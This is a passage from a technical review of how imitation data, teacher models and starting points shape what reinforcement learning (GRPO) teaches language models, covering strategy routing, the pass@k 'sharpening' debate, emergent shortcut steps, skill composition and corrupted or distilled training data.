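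The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps, half of them evaluation problems and half inversion problems. Some copies trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward solutions, and some on both, with the method for each problem chosen at random. All three groups scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The single-strategy models were nearly perfect on the type of problem that suited their strategy and scored roughly 55% to 65% on the other. The mixed models often used the wrong strategy because their training examples didn't indicate which strategy suited which type of problem.

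The researchers then ran GRPO with the same settings on problems with six to nine steps, three times for each kind of starting model. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while every mixed model reached at least 95%. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems, including for a version of RL that used only the shorter ones.

| Start and type of problem | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
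|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only, evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward only, inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only, evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward only, inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both, evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both, inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

With the wrong strategy, the models did about as well as guessing, which is right one time in eleven. This helps explain why RL didn't improve them. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, about 61% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO still gets a signal. But when the successes are lucky guesses, reinforcing them teaches the model little that could help on other problems.

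The forward-only and mixed models started out equal only on the shorter problems. On the longer ones, the forward-only models scored 57.0% overall before RL and the mixed models 47.0%. Someone who chose a starting model by its score on the RL problems would have picked the forward-only one, which scored more than 35 percentage points below the mixed one after RL.

### How a model learns which strategy to use

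The mixed models learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call routing. GRPO can teach this because it compares attempts at the same problem. On an inversion problem, backward attempts succeed more often, so the update makes backward solutions more likely for that problem. The model can apply what it has learned to new problems because the wording shows whether it must find x or the result.

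Routing was largely complete after about 40 RL training steps, but accuracy kept rising long afterwards, so the models were also getting better at the strategies themselves. This is clearest in the backward-only models, which had no other strategy to switch to but still improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems. This improvement required training on harder problems. RL on problems of two to five steps taught the mixed models a good deal of routing but made the single-strategy models slightly worse on longer problems.

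Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard selection as the main cause of the mixed models' gains and improvement as secondary. A rough calculation from the table suggests that each one's share depends on which comes first, because each adds much more once the other is in place. If the mixed models had learned to choose strategies perfectly but carried out each one only as well as the single-strategy models did before RL, they would have scored about 68%. Selection would then account for 21 points of the gain and improvement for 28. If they had improved first and still chosen at random, they would have scored about 54%, leaving about 41 points for selection.

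Routing also means that how often a model uses a strategy can be a misleading measure of whether the strategy has survived. The researchers repeated RL with evaluation problems making up 75% or 90% of the training set. In each case, the share of forward solutions came to match the share of evaluation problems, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Even when 90% of its solutions worked forwards, the model still used backward reasoning where it was needed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may have spread in models such as DeepSeek-R1 for a similar reason, because RL reinforces it on the problems where it helps.

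The results held up on arithmetic with 13 numbers, and mixed models did nearly as well when RL used problems of up to 15 steps. But the results depended on the RL settings. At the usual learning rate, the mixed models earned a final reward of 96% to 98% with every combination of group size and KL penalty that the researchers tried. At five times that rate, the reward was 96% with one combination and between 51% and 54% with the other three. A model that used a single strategy for everything would be expected to score near 50%, but the paper doesn't report which strategies these runs used. Large updates might have made one strategy dominant before the model had learned to distinguish the two types of problem.

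### One winner or several?

The studies by Zhao and Krishnamurthy point to different outcomes, but they are compatible. GSM8K consists of similar word problems, and if one format is best for nearly all of them, a model gains little by using any other. In the arithmetic task, each strategy was far better on half of the problems, so dropping one would have hurt performance badly. RL may preserve several strategies when different problems require them, and discard most of them when one does well enough on every problem.

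Ordinary training data probably lie somewhere in between. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the variety of reasoning in models that work with both images and text dropped sharply within the first 20 steps of GRPO. But *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that most of the 50 training problems it examined still had two to four distinct clusters of solutions after RL. These clusters are different ways of solving the same problem, so some variety can survive even without routing.

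A model may still be able to use a strategy that has disappeared from its answers. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a model that never starts a kind of solution and one that starts it but can't finish. One way to tell these apart is to give the model the opening of a solution, as Chen, Li and Zou did. If the model then succeeds, RL has changed its choice of strategy without removing the skill.

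These experiments support only part of the claim that the starting point decides how a model solves problems. The starting point largely determined which strategies a model had available. No forward-only model learned to work backwards during RL, although *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines how RL can produce strategies that a model was never taught. Among the available strategies, reward usually mattered more than how common a strategy was. For example, a format with 28% of the answers displaced one with 62%.

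The common account also wrongly predicts which start is best in the arithmetic task. The single-strategy models started as close to a good strategy as possible, while the mixed models were divided between two and often chose the wrong one for the problem. But the mixed models did best after RL because they had a good option for every problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that developers should include a variety of strategies in the imitation data. That advice applies when the strategies have different strengths, as these did by design. If a second strategy were worse on every problem, RL would have to eliminate it, and might eliminate the better one instead, as it did in the eight-pass model.

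Such failures would be hard to predict from the usual measurements. The same RL procedure led the four-pass and eight-pass models to different behaviour, and neither their strategy shares nor their accuracies at the start indicated that it would.

### Similar scores, different actions

Scores after RL can be just as uninformative about behaviour. Lu, Li and colleagues (*EASE-KV*, 2026) studied a language model that answers questions using stored memories, such as facts from earlier conversations. They left the language model unchanged and used RL to train a small network that sets how much influence each memory has. The settings range from −4 to +4, where −4 strongly suppresses a memory and 0 leaves its influence unchanged.

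One version of this network began RL with a preference for 0. It ended with 85% of its settings at 0 and 14% at +2, and the language model answered 75.5% of the test questions correctly. Another version began without that preference and ended with 81% of its settings at −4, but the score was almost the same, 73.5%. A third starting point led to mostly negative settings. It scored 64.3% on the development questions, compared with 75.0% and 73.2% for the first two. The starting point therefore had a lasting effect on the settings, but its effect on the score ranged from small to substantial.

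The two high-scoring networks may be more alike than their settings suggest. A setting of −4 divides a memory's weight by about 55 relative to the rest of the text, but the weights of two memories relative to each other depend only on the difference between their settings. A network that boosts a few memories and one that suppresses most of them could therefore give the same few the most weight. Comparing which memories each network favoured on the same questions would show whether this happened. Lu and colleagues also can't confirm that all the runs used identical training settings, so the starting point may not explain all of the difference. Because the language model never changed, the result concerns how a network learned to use memories rather than how a model reasons.

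## Can reinforcement learning find strategies the starting model lacked?

In the experiments with answer formats and forward or backward arithmetic, RL made the models favor some strategies they had already learned over others. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it can also produce a strategy that the starting model lacked. If it can't, a model can use only the strategies it learned before RL.

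### The dispute over sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL by giving each many attempts at every problem. If RL teaches something new, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model fails even after hundreds of tries. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of these that other researchers had trained with RL. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

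With one attempt per problem, the RL models were well ahead, but the base models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva test set than its RL version did. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

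Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They concluded that RL "sharpens" a model, making solutions it could already produce more likely, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. They argued that imitation, however, can add new ways of reasoning, because a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But RL did not always narrow the range. Of the six RL algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these test problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500.

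A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a method for prolonged RL, and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained for much longer and included puzzles that the starting model did badly on. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they found new abilities mainly in puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been trained to imitate solutions from R1. To keep it exploring, they modified GRPO in several ways, for example by periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty.

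Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested ProRL's models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. They allowed thousands of attempts on most questions and up to 16,384 on some of the puzzles. The table shows how many questions the second version of the model and its starting model each solved at least once.

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
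|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the model after RL | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

So RL gained 48 questions and lost 175. The results also varied widely between puzzles. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version solved 96% of the problems in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including Arc-1D, the RL model solved more problems than the starting model even at the largest number of attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the RL model solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the RL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

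Later studies found a wider range of results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short RL run fixed 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, the starting model already solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts, and solved every one within 64 attempts, so RL seems only to have made solutions it could already find more likely. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems after RL, compared with 85.7% after imitation alone. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

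### What many attempts can and cannot show

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if RL enables a model to solve at least one problem that the starting model would never solve, even with unlimited attempts. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every possible solution. Under this strict definition, RL could never teach such a model anything new unless the sampling program excluded unlikely tokens. A useful test therefore has to limit the number of attempts and count a capability as new when the model goes from practically never solving a problem to solving it fairly often.

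Even after 1,024 failed attempts, a model's success rate on a problem could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. The uncertainty is much larger with fewer attempts. *KARL* (2026), a study of search agents, presents successes on problems that the starting model had failed 16 times as direct evidence of new capabilities. But a model with a 5% success rate, like the one in the pen example, would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

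If RL had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for 33 gains against one loss, or for 48 gains against 175 losses.

Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Base models often write longer, less orderly solutions than RL models, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that these cutoffs can make a base model falsely appear to overtake its RL version, or hide a real overtaking.

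Even a real crossover doesn't rule out new strategies. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* analyses a model with a fixed list of strategies that it shares across problems. When different problems need different strategies, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the RL-trained model at large k. A model could learn a new strategy for some problems while using an old one less on others that need it, and its average pass@k would show only the net effect.

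The main limitation of pass@k is that it counts solved problems without distinguishing how the model solved them. Yue and colleagues tried to address this with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions was about as low as on its own most typical solutions, which suggests that RL had not taught the model to write anything unusual. However, this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. An average over tokens can also hide a decisive step that the base model was unlikely to write. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

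### Building shortcuts from single steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe at University College London, avoids much of this uncertainty. Its main experiment uses an artificial game in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pre-training, and a program could classify every step the model wrote.

The game has 20 letters, and its rules allow a player to replace each letter with certain strings. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and going the other way is a contraction. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long word to a single letter. One solution for the word ndiq is

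ndiq → qiq → qs → a

Each of these steps is a primitive, meaning that it applies a single rule. The researchers sorted all other contractions into three groups.

- A macro combines several successive contractions, such as qiq → a, which skips qs.
- A parallel contraction carries out independent contractions at once, such as ndiq → qs.
- A spurious contraction doesn't follow from the rules, such as ndi → s.

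Pre-training contained only primitives, so a macro or a parallel contraction counts as a new strategy here. The reward was 1 if the model wrote a readable chain of steps that ended in the right letter, whether or not the steps followed the rules, and 0 otherwise. Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens, which was enough to solve problems at difficulty 1 with primitives alone. Each further level needed one more primitive step, so the harder problems required shortcuts.

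The starting model had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems. It solved 10 of the 16 problems at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL on only levels 1 to 3, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

RL first made the model better at primitive contractions. Macros began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps and became more common than primitives around step 12,500. Parallel contractions came later still. By the end, most of the macros in the model's solutions were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so its success no longer depended on finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

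Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with the simpler filtering method described earlier. The simpler method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it led to many more spurious steps. To explain the difference, they consider a group of G attempts, of which n are correct. If some feature appears in k⁺ of the correct attempts and k⁻ of the wrong ones, GRPO makes it more or less common in proportion to

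√(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and a spurious step appears in two of the correct ones and three of the wrong ones. The step's rate in correct attempts minus its rate in wrong ones is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step rarer. The simpler method trains the model to imitate only the correct attempts, including the spurious step in two of them.

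### What pre-training had to supply

RL did not produce macros from every starting model. During pre-training, a program chose each step at random from those the rules allowed, and a parameter, ρ, set how much extra weight contractions received. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, the chance of a contraction was 25% with ρ = 1 and 57% with ρ = 4. A higher ρ made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. RL never reliably led to macros or parallel contractions when ρ was low, but both appeared earlier and in larger numbers when it was higher.

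To separate the two effects, the researchers pre-trained another model on data with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but with fewer of them in a row. After RL, this model behaved much like the one with ρ = 1. Seeing many contractions was therefore not enough. Although the starting model had never seen a macro, it needed to have seen the sequences of steps that macros compress.

The same team also tested Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The operation XOR gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false and, for example, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. In an imitation phase, the model learned to simplify one operation at a time, using unfamiliar symbols so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew about logic. A macro would go from A XOR (B XOR B) to A in one step.

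After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one operation at a time within the token limit. It had 16 attempts at each circuit. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. All 57 solutions used at least one valid macro.

RL had required two kinds of macro, and the model applied them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, with new variable names each time. It also applied a closely related third kind in seven of nine circuits, although RL had never required it. But it never used the rule that (X AND Y) OR X equals X, which works differently and was relevant in 11 circuits. The new strategies were operations rather than memorised strings, but they were similar to what RL had rewarded.

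These shortcuts are only modestly new, because they compress steps the model could already take. The starting version of Qwen3-4B solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, so with more tokens it would probably have solved many of the longer ones, though slowly. RL may therefore have changed how the model solved circuits more than which ones it could solve in principle.

### Combining skills learned separately

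Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked whether RL can teach a model to combine two skills. They invented biographies so that the facts could not have appeared in pre-training. The model had to memorise some of these facts, while others appeared only in the prompt. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the new chief editor's business partner. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who her business partner is.

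Some copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B imitated answers to questions that needed only memory or only the prompt ("parts" in the table). Other copies imitated answers to combined questions, which needed both. The hardest test questions involved a kind of relationship, such as "advisor", that had not appeared in any training question. The table gives accuracy on combined questions.

| Training | Familiar patterns | Unseen relationships |
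|---|---|---|
| Imitation on parts | 35.2 | 24.1 |
| Imitation on combined questions | 90.3 | 18.4 |
| Imitation on both | 80.1 | 43.3 |
| Imitation on parts, then RL on parts | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| Imitation on parts, then RL on combined questions | 73.1 | 50.9 |

The model needed both skills before RL, and copies that had learned only one generalised poorly after the same RL. Copies that had imitated a small number of combined answers started RL with about the same score as those trained on both separate skills, but improved very little. In three repeated runs with more training data, accuracy on unseen relationships after RL averaged 48.8% for models first trained on the separate skills and 31.5% for models first trained on combined questions.

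The benefit appeared quite suddenly during imitation. The researchers started RL from checkpoints after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps of imitation on the parts. From 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the score before RL rose moderately, but the score after RL jumped. The score after RL peaked at about 3,000 steps and changed little with further imitation. Four checkpoints are too few to show exactly how sharp the change was.

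Cheng and colleagues argue that RL created a new skill, because the RL model stayed ahead of a starting model trained on the separate skills, even with 512 attempts. When the starting model had imitated combined answers, the RL model's lead disappeared at about 32 attempts. But the model trained on separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of combined questions before RL, so it could sometimes combine them. RL made this far more reliable and extended it to more questions, which is a smaller claim than creating the skill. Imitation on both kinds of data also reached 43.3% on unseen relationships, so RL was not the only way to achieve this kind of generalisation.

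### Can we predict what RL will reach?

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements to make before RL. The first, full-solution support, is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The second, primitive coverage, is how well it carries out each part of the solution when told exactly what to do. If both are high, RL should mainly make existing successes more reliable. If the model can carry out the parts but rarely produces a whole solution, it needs help combining them. If both are low, it probably needs more teaching before RL.

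Qu tested these ideas with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 47215 gives 72154 and then 02154. Each combined problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. The table shows pass@1 in per cent before and after 150 GRPO updates, with the scores after RL averaged over three runs.

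| Imitation before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

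After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the combined test problems in 64 attempts at each. RL left the two Qwen models at zero, as expected if every attempt failed and GRPO had no signal, but Gemma improved to 47.6%. Qu then found that, before RL, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. The test before RL used only 9,600 attempts, so it could easily have missed successes that rare.

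Primitive coverage was less useful for predicting whether RL would help. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples almost always failed to carry out G alone, yet they improved substantially with RL. They had evidently learned to use G only as part of a longer solution. Qu acknowledges the experiments don't show that primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known.

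The survey by Hu and colleagues reconciles the two sides by suggesting that RL extends a model's abilities only when imitation has supplied the basic skills. Qu's test complicates this proposal, because the basic skills alone were not enough for two of the three models. The best sign that RL would help was an occasional complete success, even a very rare one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some apparently negative results come from testing models on tasks that RL didn't reward. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69% on each skill, but the models had never been rewarded for combining skills and rarely solved problems that required two together. On problems that required an unfamiliar approach, accuracy stayed near zero. Cheng and colleagues' fourth training method also rewarded the parts but not their combination, and RL on the parts lowered accuracy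 on familiar combined questions from 35.2% to 28.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks carries over to single skills better than the reverse.

When RL rewards combining skills, the starting model must still succeed sometimes. Even Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who saw RL only select and improve existing strategies, found that it extended short combinations to longer ones if the imitation training had included some examples. In Countdown, where trial and error sometimes works, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL alone led models to solutions with structures they had not practised. The models learned to combine two similarly simple subproblems before they learned long chains of dependent steps.

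The tasks also differ in how many new problems RL could teach the model to solve. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so RL could have added at most 3.8 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found much more change in a weaker model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, which gained the ability to solve 83 mathematics questions during RL and lost the ability to solve 104.

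Training length also explains some of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues stopped their run after 450 steps, while macros took thousands of steps to spread in the letter game. Steps are hard to compare between such different models, however. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau. But longer training doesn't guarantee a wider range, since ProRL's models trained for a long time and still lost more solvable questions than they gained.

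The two sides often mean different things by "new". Yue and colleagues look for problems that the starting model can't solve, while Abdulsalam and colleagues look for kinds of steps it doesn't take. A shortcut for a problem the model could already solve slowly is new only by the second standard, which is closer to the question of how a model solves problems.

### What the starting point still limits

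Most of the results fit the view that RL can build new strategies out of steps the model already knows, provided that the model sometimes reaches a rewarded solution by using those steps. The evidence from the letter game and the logic circuits doesn't fit the stronger claim that RL can only choose among complete strategies the starting model already has.

This limit depends on the training procedure as well as the model. More attempts per problem, easier problems at the start, rewards for intermediate steps or a small amount of imitation beforehand could each let RL find a strategy it would otherwise miss. After RL, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.2% if it had first been trained on 100 examples of combining F and G, and 0% if it had not.

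The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can find new strategies comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can check every step. It is less clear how far this applies to large models working on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, because most of the evidence there is counts of solved problems, which can't show whether the model solved them in a new way.

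## Does the teacher have to be strong, or even right?

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger teacher gives RL a better start. A teacher that can solve hard problems can supply complete solutions like those that Qwen3-1.7B needed in Qu's test, but in one experiment RL did well after models had imitated only wrong solutions.

### The case for a strong teacher

DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives some of the scores. After imitating R1's answers to 800,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.7%. With RL alone, Qwen2-Math-7B reached only 22.3%, although it belongs to an earlier generation.

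A likely reason is that R1, a very large model, had already found long solutions that work during RL, and a small model that copies them doesn't have to come across them by chance.

RL can add to what a model learns this way. Thinking Machines quotes results from Qwen3's developers, whose model scored 55.0% on the same test after imitation alone and 67.6% after imitation followed by RL.

None of these results compares two teachers before the same RL, though, so they leave the claim about teacher strength untested.

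### Imitating wrong solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately added errors to the example solutions. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about 1 billion parameters, and the GSM8K word problems. To make the errors realistic, they sorted 601 wrong solutions from an early RL run into six types, including arithmetic slips, wrong operations, invented numbers and missing steps. A program then inserted such errors into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed.

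In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution for the class size doubles 6 to get 12, then calculates 12 × 3/2 = 18. If the program changes the division to a multiplication, the last step becomes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and the example teaches the model to answer 72.

The researchers varied the type of error, whether it came in the first or last equation, the share of damaged examples (from 10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. With one undamaged set, this made 361 sets of examples. They trained a separate copy of the model to imitate each set for four passes, then gave every copy the same GRPO training on the original problems.

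Misra and colleagues report pass@2 rather than pass@1. After imitation alone, the copy of the model trained on undamaged solutions scored 43.61%, while copies trained only on damaged solutions averaged 13.80%. After RL, the average was about 60% at every level of damage. The copy trained on undamaged solutions scored 60.71%, and the lowest score among copies trained on the other 360 sets was 1.83 percentage points lower.

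RL recovered even from a start with almost no correct answers. The worst copy scored 0.04% after imitation. If it did equally badly on the training problems, about one in 300 groups of eight rollouts would have contained a success. The RL run had 40,000 steps with eight rollouts each, so GRPO would have had more than a hundred successes to reinforce even if the success rate had never risen.

The model's reasoning was also damaged less than the fall to 13.80% suggests. Accuracy fell most in the copies trained on examples with correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Those copies may have learned to work out the right number and then write down a different one, a habit that RL can remove without changing how the model solves the problem.

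### Why eight wrong sums were enough

Misra and colleagues then replaced the word problems with three-line examples about adding two numbers. In the wrong versions, even the sum was nonsense, such as 26 for 655 + 115. The sets contained between eight and 256 examples.

| Imitation before RL | Accuracy after RL (pass@2) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93 |
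| Eight wrong sums | 69.30 |
| Best set of correct sums | 69.82 |

Nearly every set of sums, right or wrong, led to a higher score than any of the 361 sets of full solutions. Eight wrong sums can teach a model where to put its reasoning and how to mark its final answer, but not how to solve word problems. Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches the form of a solution, while RL teaches the reasoning.

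In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, wrong solutions also prepared Llama well for RL, but the form alone was not enough. The results may differ because OLMo-2-1B could already solve some GSM8K problems by ordinary arithmetic, whereas Llama rarely used the trial and error that Countdown rewards.

The score of 35.00% without imitation is also a poor measure of how well that model could reason. The grading program accepted an answer only if it followed an exact marker, and the model's outputs were badly formatted. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1% of the test, and the models with other starts led by less than 10 percentage points. RL may have barely improved the model, since the base model had a pass@1 of 21.99% before any training, and a pass@2 of 35.00% is compatible with any pass@1 from 17.5% to 35%. A reward for correct formatting, like the one DeepSeek used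 for R1-Zero, might have closed much of the gap.

It is less clear why sums worked better than full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions tied the model to particular ways of reasoning and left RL less room to explore. But the amount of imitation also differed, since the model got eight updates from the eight sums and about 7,000 from the full set of solutions. Training a copy on eight full solutions would help separate the two explanations. The gap between eight correct and eight wrong sums is even harder to explain, because a wrong sum should be no more useful than a correct one, and the gap may be due to chance.

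This result comes from one small model on one easy set of problems. On harder problems, a model may not have a workable strategy for RL to improve, and examples that demonstrate one could matter much more. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model that imitated examples with missing steps still skipped more steps than the others after RL.

### How a strong teacher can make a student worse

Imitation can damage skills that the examples don't cover. When researchers trained models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, some of the trained models became much worse at mathematics, especially at problems that need long reasoning. Their scores for general knowledge and following instructions mostly did not fall.

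Weak teachers tended to cause more damage, but Qwen models also got worse after imitating Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. Copying a teacher's lack of ability therefore does not seem to fully explain the damage. The damage was also only weakly related to how improbable the student found the teacher's answers, and lists of three-digit numbers did less harm although the student found them even more improbable. This is evidence against the explanation that very improbable text changes the student's weights too much.

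Imitation does not seem to act like random noise in the weights. The researchers trained the student on a mix of two kinds of examples, each with its own label in the prompt. The student was worse at mathematics under one label but not the other, whereas random noise should have hurt it under both.

The remaining explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but isn't good at reasoning that way. A model's habits of laying out steps, choosing notation and checking results developed together with its skill, so the teacher's habits may not work as well for it, even if they suit the teacher. In line with this, briefly training a student to imitate its own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its ability, although those answers had nothing to do with the mathematics tests. Starting the student's solution with text from the original model also helped. For models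 that can reason before they answer, training on the teacher's answers without any reasoning did less harm.

If a few unrelated chat answers can restore a skill, imitation can't have erased it. RL was less reliable. GRPO on competition problems often restored lost performance, but not consistently, though better settings might have done more. In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, by contrast, performance recovered from all 361 sets, perhaps because RL there ran until scores stopped rising on easy problems. A model that has taken on an unsuitable style may also need more than a correction to its final answers.

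### Agents that copied the wrong habits

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in AI agents. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, and the students were three smaller models. One task was to find and buy a suitable item in a simulated online shop, and the other was to help airline and retail customers. The table gives success rates before and after the students imitated the teacher's attempts.

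| Model | Shopping | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 53.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 → 19.1 | 24.5 → 50.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 → 16.4 | 42.4 → 53.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 → 15.0 | 47.8 → 53.3 |

All three students improved at customer service and got worse at shopping, although the teacher was better than each of them at both. While shopping, they kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned how the teacher searched but not when it stopped.

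Zeng and colleagues then ran 300 steps of GRPO on the customer-service tasks, starting from different versions of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The version that had imitated the teacher earned more reward than the original model on the training tasks, but did no better on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that imitating solutions to the same tasks later used in RL taught the model task-specific patterns, which RL then strengthened. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one model.

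*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model can keep some of its teacher's habits after RL. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer customers' questions about a referral programme. The model could answer, ask for more information, pass the customer to a human or end the exchange. One version imitated selected attempts by GPT-5.5 before RL, while another went straight to RL with the same reward.

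| Model | Requests answered | Answers with hallucinations | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the teacher | 70.9 | 15.8 | 82.9 |
| Imitation | 60.2 | 13.6 | 80.4 |
| Imitation, then RL | 77.0 | 9.4 | 74.2 |
| RL alone | 88.9 | 8.6 | 71.5 |

A hallucination here is a claim that the agent's evidence doesn't support, or a breach of the agent's response rules. On all three measures, the model trained by imitation and then RL fell between the model trained only by imitation and the one trained only by RL. So the starting point still mattered after RL. The KL penalty can't explain this, because the researchers had switched it off. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that imitation passed on some of GPT-5.5's preferences about when and how to respond, and that RL only partly changed them.

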